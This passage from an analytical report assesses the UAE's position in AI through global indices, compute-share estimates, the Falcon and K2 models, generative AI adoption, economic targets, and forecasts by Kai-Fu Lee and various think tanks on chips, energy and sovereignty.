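Other indices show a similar gap between plans and capability. The consultancy BCG sorts countries into four groups by AI maturity. Its *The GCC AI Pulse* places the UAE and Saudi Arabia in the second-highest group, the "contenders", and no Gulf country in the highest, the "pioneers". On average, the Gulf states scored almost as high as the pioneers for ambition but well below the world average for skills, investment and research.

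Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, rates how ready 188 governments are to use AI in public services. For 2024 it ranked the UAE 13th according to the headline of *UAE government ranks 13th globally and first in MENA* (Al Khawaldeh, 2025), or 12th according to the article's text. Either rank is a good result, but a government can be well prepared to use AI in a country that develops very little of it.

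The UAE does worst on safeguards. It came 55th in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), with 38.54 points out of 100. It scored 1.76 for the involvement of civil-society groups, against 33.27 for China, which came 42nd overall. One would expect a low score in an absolute monarchy where independent organisations have little room to work. But Singapore scored only 3.30 on the same measure and still came 40th, so the UAE's low rank also reflects weak scores elsewhere, including 27.12 for AI in public services. The government heavily promotes its use of AI in those services, but use alone does not earn points in the index.

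The UAE also ranks near the top in disclosed state spending. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls and national AI programmes, cites an index from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in which the UAE and Japan account for more than two-thirds of all disclosed investment in sovereign AI. Some governments disclose far less than others, and the UAE has announced much more than it has paid out. The think tank also found that national data centres built to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly shift countries' dependence to another layer of American technology, which fits what happened with G42 and Nvidia.

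### The UAE's share of the world's computing power

Direct measures avoid the problem of how to weight the parts of an index, but good data are scarce. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's estimates, put the world's total AI computing power at the end of 2025 at about 17.1 million H100 equivalents, in data centres that could draw about 29.6 gigawatts. Both totals are approximate because Epoch AI inferred them largely from chip sales.

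Ray and colleagues put the UAE's data-centre capacity at 414 megawatts, which would be 1.4% of the world total. The figure comes from an October 2025 press release by a market-research firm, about centres that rent space to other companies. It includes ordinary servers for websites and offices, so it overstates AI capacity, but it may also leave out buildings that cloud companies run for themselves. It predates both the Iranian attacks and the 300 megawatts that Khazna finished in December 2026.

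The UAE's share is lower when measured by chips. Microsoft's Biden-era licences covered about 7,000 H100 equivalents, and G42's licence of November 2025 allowed up to 35,000 GB300s, each worth roughly two and a half H100s. World capacity had been growing 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate would reach about 56 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2026.

| Chips in the UAE | H100 equivalents | Share of 56 million |
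|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Biden-era licences | 7,000 | 0.01% |
| The same, plus all of G42's first licence | 95,000 | 0.2% |
| Microsoft's chips, plus a full first 200 megawatts of the campus | 215,000 | 0.4% |
| Microsoft's chips, plus a full gigawatt of Stargate UAE | 1 million | 1.9% |

Only the first row describes chips known to have been installed. The 7,000 is too low as a total, because Microsoft and other American companies received more licences in late 2025 and have not all said how many chips they brought in. A reasonable estimate of the UAE's share of the world's AI computing in December 2026 is between 0.1% and 1%. The country produces about 0.5% of the world's economic output, so its share of AI computing is probably in line with the size of its economy. A full gigawatt would put it well above that, but the world total will have grown again by the time the campus is that large.

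These estimates rule out a 2025 ranking by the American company TRG Datacentres that placed the UAE second in the world for AI, behind only the United States, as MEA Tech Watch's *UAE Ranked World's No. 2 in AI Capability, Surpassing Tech Giants* reported. TRG credited the country with 23.1 million H100 equivalents, 188,000 advanced chips and 6,400 megawatts, according to Middle East Online's *UAE consolidates position as global AI superpower*. The first figure is more computing power than Epoch AI found in the whole world, and it would require each of the 188,000 chips to match 123 H100s. Emirati and regional media repeated the ranking despite these implausible figures, which probably include announced projects, such as the 5-gigawatt campus, as well as working ones.

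### Models, papers and specialists

The UAE does not appear in Stanford HAI's chart of notable models released in 2025, which includes five places with just one model each, among them Singapore and France. Epoch AI chooses the models for their performance, historical importance or citations, and credits a model to a country if at least one of its authors works there. The chart covers only selected countries, so the UAE may have had a notable model that is not shown. But none of that year's Falcon or K2 models much impressed Epoch AI. K2 Horizon was released in September 2026, too late to be included.

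Falcon-180B does appear elsewhere in the Stanford report, among 13 well-known models whose training emissions the team estimated. Its training emitted about 2,970 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 72,800 for Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025. Emissions depend on the power source as well as the amount of computing, so this 24-fold difference is only a rough guide to how much the largest training runs grew in two years.

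The UAE does better in research papers. It ranked 14th in the world by papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, one of the main machine-learning conferences, according to Ray and colleagues. MBZUAI probably produced most of the country's accepted papers. Papers take fewer resources to produce than models, since a professor with a few dozen chips can write a good one.

The UAE's rank for AI talent depends on the measure. Gulf Today's *UAE among top 20 countries attracting AI talent globally* (2025) ranks the country 16th, with 0.7% of the world's AI specialists, about five times its share of the world's population. The Stanford tool placed it 26th of 32 countries for talent concentration, the proportion of workers who have AI skills. Most countries on Stanford's list are rich and well educated, so the UAE can be far above the world average and still rank near the bottom.

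The UAE does much better on growth. Its concentration of AI talent rose 121% between 2019 and 2025, and it had the second-highest net inflow of AI specialists, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE, Saudi Arabia leadership highlighted in Stanford AI Index*. High growth rates are easier to reach from a low starting level, but more than doubling in six years is real progress. Employers asked for AI skills in 2.87% of Emirati job advertisements, according to Entrepreneur Middle East's *UAE Ranked Among World's Top AI Hubs in New Stanford Index*. All these figures predate the war with Iran, so the next edition of the Stanford index will better show whether the gains last.

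### How many residents use AI

The UAE's best result is in adoption. Microsoft regularly estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, such as a chatbot, during a given period. The UAE's share rose from 59.4% in the first half of 2025 to 64.0% at the end of the year and 70.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Zawya's *Microsoft AI Diffusion Report highlights the UAE's continued progress in AI adoption*.

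Generative AI use in the UAE reached 73.3% in the second quarter, according to the Thai news report *Microsoft เผยการใช้ Gen AI ทั่วโลกเพิ่มต่อเนื่อง UAE-สิงคโปร์นำ* (RYT9, 2026). Singapore was second with 64.3%, and the world average was 18.8%. MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026) reports that the comparison covered 147 economies.

Microsoft owns part of G42, so it has a financial interest in the UAE's rise in AI. Its ranking method therefore deserves scrutiny, though Microsoft applies the same method to every country, and Singapore ranked close behind the UAE without a comparable deal.

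The estimates come from telemetry, the usage records that software sends back to its maker, so unlike a survey they don't depend on people remembering or admitting that they use AI. But Microsoft sees only part of what people do on their devices and has to estimate the rest, including chatbot use on phones running Apple's or Google's software. An error in that step could be large in a country where people own unusually many devices, or where much of the workforce is temporary and hard to count. Microsoft (2026) concedes that no single metric is perfect and calls its own the strongest available for comparing countries.

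The measure also counts someone who asked a chatbot for one recipe in three months the same as a programmer who uses an AI agent all day. It is therefore a good measure of how widely AI has spread but a poor one of how much work AI does.

Stanford HAI also reports 64% for the UAE, but its figures match Microsoft's for the end of 2025 so closely that they are almost certainly the same data. Surveys are a more independent check. In November 2026, *AI used by 85 per cent of UAE workers* (Abigael, 2026) reported on a study of more than 5,000 residents. Many workers who used AI feared it would take their jobs, and many residents had asked it for advice on health or investments. An earlier survey in the Stanford report found that more than 80% of Emirati employees regularly used AI at work.

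Surveys in the UAE may underrepresent building workers, drivers and domestic staff, who make up much of the workforce and are harder to reach than office workers. The 85% figure may therefore be too high for workers as a whole. But usage records, which have different weaknesses, also give very high figures. It is likely that most adults in the UAE use AI at least occasionally, and that few if any countries have a higher share.

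The government's own figure is less useful because it is ambiguous. Officials announced that federal bodies had reached "97 per cent utilisation of AI tools", according to Khaleej Times' *Talent, ecosystem surge push UAE into global AI elite*. This could mean that 97% of the bodies use some AI tool, that 97% of their staff do, or that they use 97% of the tools they have bought.

High AI use has little to do with building AI. The United States, home of most of the leading models, ranked 24th in adoption at the end of 2025, with 28.3%. Adoption tends to rise with income, and the UAE is rich, very well connected and full of working-age people who moved there for jobs. Its government also constantly promotes AI and trains its staff to use it. These causes are hard to separate, and some of the UAE's lead would probably exist without a national strategy.

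### Results against the economic targets

High adoption should eventually raise output, which is the goal of the official targets. The strategy's target of AED 335 billion ($91 billion) is about 17% of the UAE's 2024 GDP, which Oliver Wyman Forum's *Overall Index* gives as $528 billion. No official statistic shows how much of the target the country has achieved, because national accounts divide output into industries such as oil, construction and finance, and AI is a tool that all of them use.

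Studies of AI at work allow a rough check on the $91 billion target. Stanford HAI summarises experiments that found productivity gains of 14–26% in customer support and software development, and weaker or negative effects in work that needs more judgement. If AI made workers 20% more productive in jobs that produce a tenth of the country's output, GDP would rise by about 2%, or $11 billion, roughly an eighth of the target. Reaching $91 billion would require the same gain across about 86% of the economy, including oil production, hotels and building sites.

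That is implausible with the tools of 2025, when fewer than 10% of organisations had deployed AI agents in almost every business function. But AI models have improved greatly since those experiments, and systems that complete whole jobs could raise output far more than assistants do. The target for 2031 is therefore still possible, though current evidence doesn't suggest that the country is most of the way there.

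The other main target is for the digital economy to grow from 9.7% of GDP in 2022 to 19.4% within ten years. Ray and colleagues, who also mistake this for an AI target, cite no results for it or for the AED 335 billion. If the share grew by the same amount each year, it would be almost 14% by the end of 2026. A published figure could show whether growth is on pace, if it used the same definition of the digital economy as in 2022.

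Other economic figures are weak evidence about AI. The non-oil share of GDP has grown, but it also rises when tourism or property does well, or when oil prices fall. Building data centres adds to GDP as investment, but chips make up about half the cost or more, and statisticians subtract imports, so imported chips add almost nothing in the year they arrive.

The war makes the 2026 figures even harder to interpret. If output fell because flights stopped and visitors stayed away, the fall would hide any gains from AI, and a strong recovery in 2027 could look like an AI boom. Statisticians could avoid much of this problem by recording how heavily each firm in the UAE used AI and comparing its output per worker over several years with that of similar firms that used it less. The state owns many of the largest employers and could order them to report the data.

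## What the UAE's record says about forecasts of AI leadership

People who forecast which countries will lead in AI tend to focus on one main cause, such as a country's size, its money and energy, its control over chips, or how widely it uses AI. The UAE is a useful test of these theories because its strengths are uneven. It has money, energy and a very high rate of AI use, but few people and no factories that make advanced chips.

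### Only the United States and China

Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who used to run Google's business in China, made the best-known forecast in the 2018 book *AI Superpowers*. Lee expected China to overtake the United States within a decade and smaller countries to align with one or the other, according to Chandler's *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (2018). Asked which countries were well placed for an AI economy, Lee named only those two, according to Quartz's *The list of countries that will benefit from the AI revolution*. Lee reasoned that AI improves with data, so the companies with the most users keep extending their lead and take most of the profit.

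For the UAE, this meant that it would build no leading model and would have to choose between the United States and China. Both predictions came true. K2 Horizon, its best model of 2026, trailed the best Chinese and American models. G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers to get American chips. "We put all our eggs in one basket working with the U.S.," an Emirati strategist told the CSIS scholars. The choice covered only sensitive technology, though, and the UAE kept trading heavily with China.

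Lee's forecast about China runs to 2028, but at the end of 2026 the best models are still American. The Wire China's retrospective on Lee's book found that most of the activity had taken place in the United States alone. That assessment understates China's position in 2026, when the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, are only a few months behind the best closed ones.

Being right about the UAE is weak evidence for Lee's theory, because almost no country has built a leading model. Anyone who predicted that every country would fail would have been right almost every time. In March 2025 Lee made a riskier forecast, that DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would dominate in China, and xAI, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the United States, according to TechNode's *01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee predicts the endgame of China's AI models* (2025). This forecast was much less accurate than the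 one about countries. Sixteen months later, two of the strongest Chinese open-weight models came from Moonshot and Zhipu, neither of which he had named.

The Portulans Institute's *Programmable Sovereignty* presents a narrower version of the two-country view, in which only the United States and China can afford to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. The UAE's record supports this version more strongly than the broader one, because the country has spent tens of billions of dollars and still cannot make or import an advanced chip without American consent.

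### Money and energy

Others expected the Gulf to become a third centre of AI. The region has gas, sunlight, land and, according to PYMNTS's *Saudi Arabia and UAE Vie for Middle East AI Supremacy*, about $5 trillion in sovereign wealth. In May 2025 Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told CNN that the Gulf could well become the third-biggest power in AI, although a shortage of talent might hold it back (Gunia, *Will 'massive' Gulf deals cement the US lead*). SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, wrote that the new agreements would "noticeably shift the balance of power" (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025, *AI Arrives In The Middle East*).

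The Middle East Institute estimated that the six Gulf monarchies could together account for 5–10% of new AI chips installed worldwide over the next decade. If the world's AI computing power kept growing 3.3-fold a year, it rose by about 39 million H100 equivalents in 2026, and the low end of the estimate would be almost 2 million of those. G42's licence of November 2025 allowed about 88,000. American companies brought more into the UAE, but the country's share of the world total was still below 1%.

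The Gulf has most of the decade left to build, but its plans may be too small. The 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and the 6 gigawatts that Saudi Arabia's Humain wants to build would together hold about 11 million H100 equivalents if filled with today's chips. Even if the world kept adding computing power at only its 2026 rate, ten years of additions would come to 390 million H100 equivalents, and the two projects would make up 3% of that. Reaching 5% would therefore take much more than completing the two largest plans.

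Electricity is less abundant than the forecasts suggest. PwC figures cited by the CSIS scholars put the UAE's generating capacity in 2030 at 26.6 gigawatts and its consumption at 21.2, which leaves 5.4 gigawatts to spare. The full five-gigawatt campus would use nearly all of that. Zanon calculated in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (October 2026) that the campus could draw as much as a quarter of the country's current demand. The surplus is easily enough for the first gigawatt, but anything close to five would need new power stations.

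The war exposed another gap in the forecasts. They counted the Gulf's position between Europe, Asia and Africa as an advantage, which it is for cables, but it also puts the data centres within range of Iran. Officials began planning to spread the campus over several sites because a single large site would be too easy to hit (Stan, 2026, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*).

Money and energy explain the UAE's data centres fairly well but do little to explain how its models have performed. Emirati institutes spent only tens of millions of dollars on the final training runs of Falcon-180B and K2 Horizon. Abu Dhabi could have paid for a run a hundred times larger, so a lack of money cannot be why its models fell behind.

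### Control of chips

A third group of forecasters looked at who sells the chips. In April 2025 the Center for New American Security's *Five Objectives to Guide U.S. AI Diffusion* called computing power America's "most defensible advantage". It recommended keeping limits on countries that could overtake the United States, naming the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule to make large clusters harder to plan in countries like the UAE and to push more building into the United States. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* agreed that the limits would have a real effect, but argued that the damage would fall on American companies.

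The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply, so neither forecast was properly tested. Under the rule, G42 could have applied for up to 320,000 advanced chips through 2027. Until July 2026, it held permission for the equivalent of about 88,000 H100s, roughly a quarter as many, even though people had called the rule strict and the later policy loose. The number of licences issued is therefore a better guide for forecasters than the text of the rule.

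The UAE has not overtaken anyone since the limits ended, but this proves little so far because G42's first chips under the new policy arrived only in May 2026. The think tank's point was also about what the two countries could do with enough chips, which nobody has yet tested.

Control over chips has largely decided when and where large data centres appeared in the UAE, but it explains much less about the quality of Emirati models. TII finished training Falcon-180B on rented machines months before the licence requirement reached the Gulf. TII could have kept renting, but the next Falcon used about a twelfth of the compute. Chinese developers had worse access to chips over the same years and built better models. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites DeepSeek as evidence that clever engineering can make up for missing hardware.

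Chinese laboratories succeeded with fewer chips than their American rivals, but probably with more than the export rules were meant to allow. Smugglers have been supplying China with advanced chips, according to CNAS. In November 2026, Washington tightened the rules on renting chips abroad, partly because Chinese companies could also get access to chips that way.

### Wide use

Lee also made the opposite kind of argument. In November 2018 he said that countries were competing to put AI to use rather than to invent it, and that China's huge population gave it the advantage, according to Fortune's *Ex-Google exec Kai-Fu Lee says China is winning the race* (2018). The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes the fullest historical case for this view in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which argues that countries have pulled ahead by spreading a new technology through their whole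 economy, even when others invented more of it. In January 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, applied a similar idea to exports. He wrote that the country that spread its technology abroad fastest would probably win the contest for influence, according to the CSIS scholars.

Wide use of AI has not made the UAE a leader in the field. The UAE has the highest share of residents using generative AI of any country Microsoft tracks, while the United States, which built most of the best models, ranked 24th. High use also did little for Emirati developers, because most residents use foreign chatbots, whose operators get the data and revenue. Lee's argument depends on a large home market served by domestic companies, and the UAE has neither.

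Ding's theory concerns economic growth over decades, so nine years in one country cannot refute it. A fair test would be whether Emirati output per worker grows faster than in similar economies during the 2030s. The official target of AED 335 billion also depends on such growth.

More recently, Lee has described AI as a set of parallel contests with different winners, according to VentureBeat's *Kai-Fu Lee's brutal assessment*. This view fits the UAE better than any single-cause theory. The country came first in AI use, bought stakes in the leading AI companies and attracted one of the largest AI campuses planned outside the United States, but it fell behind in models.

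### Forecasts with something to check

| Forecast | Made | Position in December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon makes the UAE a new power at the frontier | 2023 | Best Emirati model well behind the American and Chinese leaders | Wrong |
| G42 has hundreds of megawatts in operation by the end of 2026 | Late 2024 | 300 MW of new buildings finished; most not yet in use | Probably missed by some months |
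| G42 reaches several gigawatts by the end of 2027, including sites abroad | Late 2024 | No gigawatt site finished | Open, very unlikely |
| G42 builds 10 to 100 times its Microsoft capacity | Late 2024 | 31 times announced, 1.25 times finished | No date, so not yet wrong |
| The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE run in 2026 | May 2025 | Buildings finished, testing under way | Probably missed by some months |

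Falcon's developers ranked their largest model just behind GPT-4, and the UAE seemed to have joined the leaders. The ranking was defensible on the tests of the time, but it was a mistake to assume the country would keep that position. A single training run shows that a laboratory had the money and staff for that run, but it is little evidence of whether anyone will pay for one ten times larger a year later.

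In private conversations in late 2024, G42 executives told the CSIS scholars that they hoped to build 10 to 100 times the 160 megawatts in the company's Microsoft agreement, and that they could see about 5 gigawatts of data centres inside the UAE. Seven months later the two governments announced a campus of exactly that size. The announcement was important because it showed that Washington had agreed to the plan, but it was not independent evidence that the UAE could carry it out, so a forecaster who counted it separately from G42's stated ambition would have counted the same plan twice.

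The executives' dated targets are more useful. They expected about 100 megawatts by the end of 2025, hundreds by the end of 2026, and several gigawatts by the end of 2027, including a planned site in Kenya. No public count shows whether the 2025 target was met. The 2026 target was close to being met if finished buildings count, but a data centre in testing does not serve customers. The 2027 target looks out of reach. UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*, a promotional page, gives G42's estimate of three years to complete the first gigawatt, which points to 2028.

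OpenAI expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026, and UAE Preferred later narrowed this to the third quarter. Telecompaper reported that the two buildings were only entering commissioning in December. The forecast is best judged by whether most of the 200 megawatts are serving customers, and by that standard it will almost certainly fail. If the capacity is ready in March 2027, the job will have taken about 1.4 times as long as planned, which is respectable for a first building in a country under missile attack.

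### Countries with a different mix of strengths

Saudi Arabia is the closest match for the UAE, with similar energy resources, a similar government and at least as much money. It set up its AI champion, Humain, in May 2025, seven years after G42. Humain has an Arabic model called ALLaM (Soliman, 2026, *AI, the Gulf, and the US*). The Saudi newspaper Al Eqtisadiah (2026) reported that in September 2026 Humain was planning more than 6 gigawatts of computing capacity and said the work was on schedule despite the war.

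The UAE's longer preparation shows in its research. Its K2 models compete with good general models, while Saudi Arabia's ALLaM is mainly an Arabic model. But the preparation made no difference to the first large chip licences. In November 2025 Washington gave Saudi Arabia's six-month-old Humain the same allowance as the UAE's G42. The UAE gained the better export status only in July 2026, partly for defence reasons.

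France has many more home-grown AI researchers than the UAE and puts much less state money into the field. Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023 by former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers, has stayed near the front longer than Falcon did. In December 2025 it released an open-weight model with 675 billion parameters, almost twice as many as K2 Horizon has. Yet Mistral is still a step behind the American and Chinese leaders, roughly where the UAE ended up with more state money and fewer researchers. Mistral is also counting on a campus near Paris that MGX is helping to pay for.

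Germany and Britain each had a famous AI developer when Falcon appeared. Germany's Aleph Alpha announced more than $500 million of funding in November 2023, but less than a year later it gave up competing on general language models and turned to software that helps companies and governments use AI. Stability AI, the London company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, ran short of money, and its founder left in March 2024. Britain still has many excellent researchers, but a large number work for Google DeepMind, so an American company owns much of what they make. Stanford's researchers counted one notable British model for 2025.

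These failures help to explain Falcon's. The UAE's absolute monarchy, borrowed French engineers and tiny citizenry cannot explain setbacks in Heidelberg and London during the same two years. The shared cause is more likely the market, in which American companies were putting billions into each new generation of models while Meta and the Chinese laboratories gave strong models away. EnterpriseAM describes European developers as struggling with the same two pressures. By April 2026 the Baker Institute (2026), at Rice University in Texas, considered Europe well behind in chip making, data centres and AI software.

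South Korea did better, with eight notable models in 2025. It has large technology companies, many engineers who are citizens, and factories that make memory for AI chips. Its government runs a contest among domestic teams to build a national model. In January 2026 it eliminated Naver, the country's largest internet company, partly for using a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The first K2 Think, which MBZUAI built on top of Qwen, would have failed the same test. No Korean model has reached the frontier, so South Korea only partly contradicts the two-country view. But it shows that a middle-sized country can sustain several capable laboratories, which Abu Dhabi did not manage with money alone.

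China's laboratories are the best evidence that people and competition matter more than the number of chips, at least for developers a few months behind the leading models. DeepSeek overtook Falcon with no more compute than TII had already used, and the newer research that helped it was available to TII too. China has thousands of experienced engineers and several companies that can hurt one another's business by releasing a better model, while TII had one strong team, no domestic rival in English-language models and no customers to lose.

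### What a single country can prove

One case can disprove a universal claim. The UAE shows that money and energy are not enough to produce a leading model, and that a country with about 1.2 million citizens can briefly have the top open model. It also shows that a state can become an important location for AI without being good at developing it.

It is impossible to tell from the UAE's case alone how much each cause contributed to Falcon's decline. Between 2022 and 2024, TII lost its lead engineers, its rivals multiplied their budgets, and G42 turned to data centres. Any one of these could have been enough to cause the decline. Comparing the UAE with other countries narrows the possibilities, but those countries differ from it in many ways, and six or seven cases are too few to separate the causes statistically.

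Selection bias is also a problem, because researchers study the UAE this much only after it did something surprising in 2023. Other governments bought chips and trained national models, but their programmes failed unnoticed and nobody evaluates them. A forecaster who learns only from countries that made the news will overestimate how often national AI programmes succeed.

### How long a lead lasts

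Falcon-40B ranked first among open models in May 2023, and Meta's Llama 2 passed it in July. Falcon-180B came out on 6 September. By early November, the top pretrained model on the same ranking was Yi-34B, which had less than a fifth as many parameters as Falcon-180B. Its developer, Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI, decided to stop training the largest models in January 2025.

Both of Falcon's leads lasted about two months. If rivals overtake the leader at a steady rate and the average lead lasts *m* months, the chance of still leading after *t* months is:

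chance = e^(−t/m)

If a lead lasts two months on average, the chance of keeping first place for a year is e^(−6), or about 0.2%. That average comes from only two leads, and 2023 was an unusually crowded year, but even an average of six months gives only 14%. A lead can last longer in a field with few competitors, such as Arabic-language models, but it is weaker evidence of a country's general ability.

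For a forecast of more than a few months, the next training run therefore matters more than the current ranking, especially who will run it and how much compute they will have. In September 2023, while Falcon-180B was still in first place, anyone who checked could have seen trouble coming, because the three people who had run the last training run were leaving and TII had announced no larger successor.

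### How to discount announced sums and gigawatts

MGX probably paid between 2% and 3% of the headline total of its AI deals, because most of the money in each deal came from others. The headline total is a reasonable starting point for forecasting how much the world will spend on AI, but it overstates Emirati spending by a factor of 30 to 50.

The 6 gigawatts Humain plans would cost about $180 billion if each gigawatt costs $30 billion, as the first one in Abu Dhabi will. Al Eqtisadiah reported that in September 2026 Humain was trying to raise an initial $2.5 billion from investors, or 1.4% of that total. It may borrow or raise more later, but a forecaster should not treat the rest as already committed.

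For data centres, each stage of the work deserves its own figure:

| Stage of the Abu Dhabi campus | Megawatts | Share of the announced total |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5,000 | 100% |
| Named builder, operators and first tenant | 1,000 | 20% |
| Buildings finished | 200 | 4% |
| Chips licensed to G42 before July 2026 | about 84 | 1.7% |
| Known to be serving customers | 0 | 0% |

The finished 4% of the campus took 19 months. At that pace the whole campus would take about 40 years, but that estimate is far too pessimistic because builders get faster and work on several buildings at once. Still, finishing by the end of 2035 would require adding more than 500 megawatts a year, about four times the rate so far. The pace also depends on finding tenants. When Stargate UAE was new, Emirati leaders were still looking for other companies to fill the rest of the site, according to IEEE ComSoc's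 *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*.

Large projects also fail when any one of several things goes wrong, so the chances of each part succeeding should be multiplied. For example, someone forecasting whether the first gigawatt will be working by the end of 2028 might put the probability that the money arrives at 90%, that American permission lasts at 85%, that Iran does no serious damage at 80%, and that the builders finish on time at 50%. The product is about 31%. These figures are illustrative, and some of the risks go together, but the calculation shows how a plan can be unlikely to succeed even when each part looks likely.

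### Who holds the licence and who uses the computers

Most counts of national AI power start with the computers inside a country's borders. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, a study by researchers at the universities of Oxford and Aalto, also considers which country's companies own the data centres and which country's supply the chips. The nine large cloud providers it covered had AI chips in only 33 countries, and in 24 of those the equipment was good enough to train models, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*.

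The UAE's history suggests two more questions, about permission and use.

| | Training of Falcon-180B | Training of Jais 2 | Stargate UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the computers are | Amazon's cloud | United States | Abu Dhabi |
| Who paid for or owns them | Amazon | Emirati partners | G42 |
| Whose chips they use | American | American | American |
| Whether they need US export permission | No | No | Yes |
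| Who decides what they run | TII | The Jais team | Mainly OpenAI and Oracle |

So far, Emirati researchers have had the most freedom on computers outside the country, while the largest cluster at home, Stargate UAE, will mostly run other people's work. Counting chips by location would make Stargate UAE look like a great advance in Emirati capability and would leave out Jais, although the country controlled much more of Jais.

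European politicians are arguing over similar questions. In March 2026 the heads of 25 European cloud companies asked the EU to write ownership and "effective control" requirements into its planned law on cloud computing and AI, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026). Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* surveys the products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell as "sovereign". It finds that they can give a country more control over its data and computers, but often only rearrange its dependence.

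Control over data is still worth having. Emirati law generally requires health data to stay in the country, and G42's health company has collected about 700,000 DNA samples for a national genome project. G42 told the CSIS scholars that, because of its encryption, a foreign government that demanded such data from the cloud provider would get files it could not read. If that works, the encryption would protect Emirati patients' records from the American government even in a data centre full of American chips, but it would not secure the supply of chips.

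"Compute is the new oil," Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told the BBC for *The Gulf bets big on AI as it seeks the 'new oil'*. The comparison makes the Gulf's position look stronger than it is. Abu Dhabi owns its oil and can leave it in the ground until it is needed, but it imports its chips, which are out of date in about five years, and a foreign government can block further deliveries.

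G42's exemption from chip licences ends on 6 April 2027 unless the company has become American or Washington extends it. If American investors take a majority of G42 before then, the campus will pass from Emirati to American ownership even though no chips move. Forecasts based only on the number of chips in Abu Dhabi will not reflect that change.
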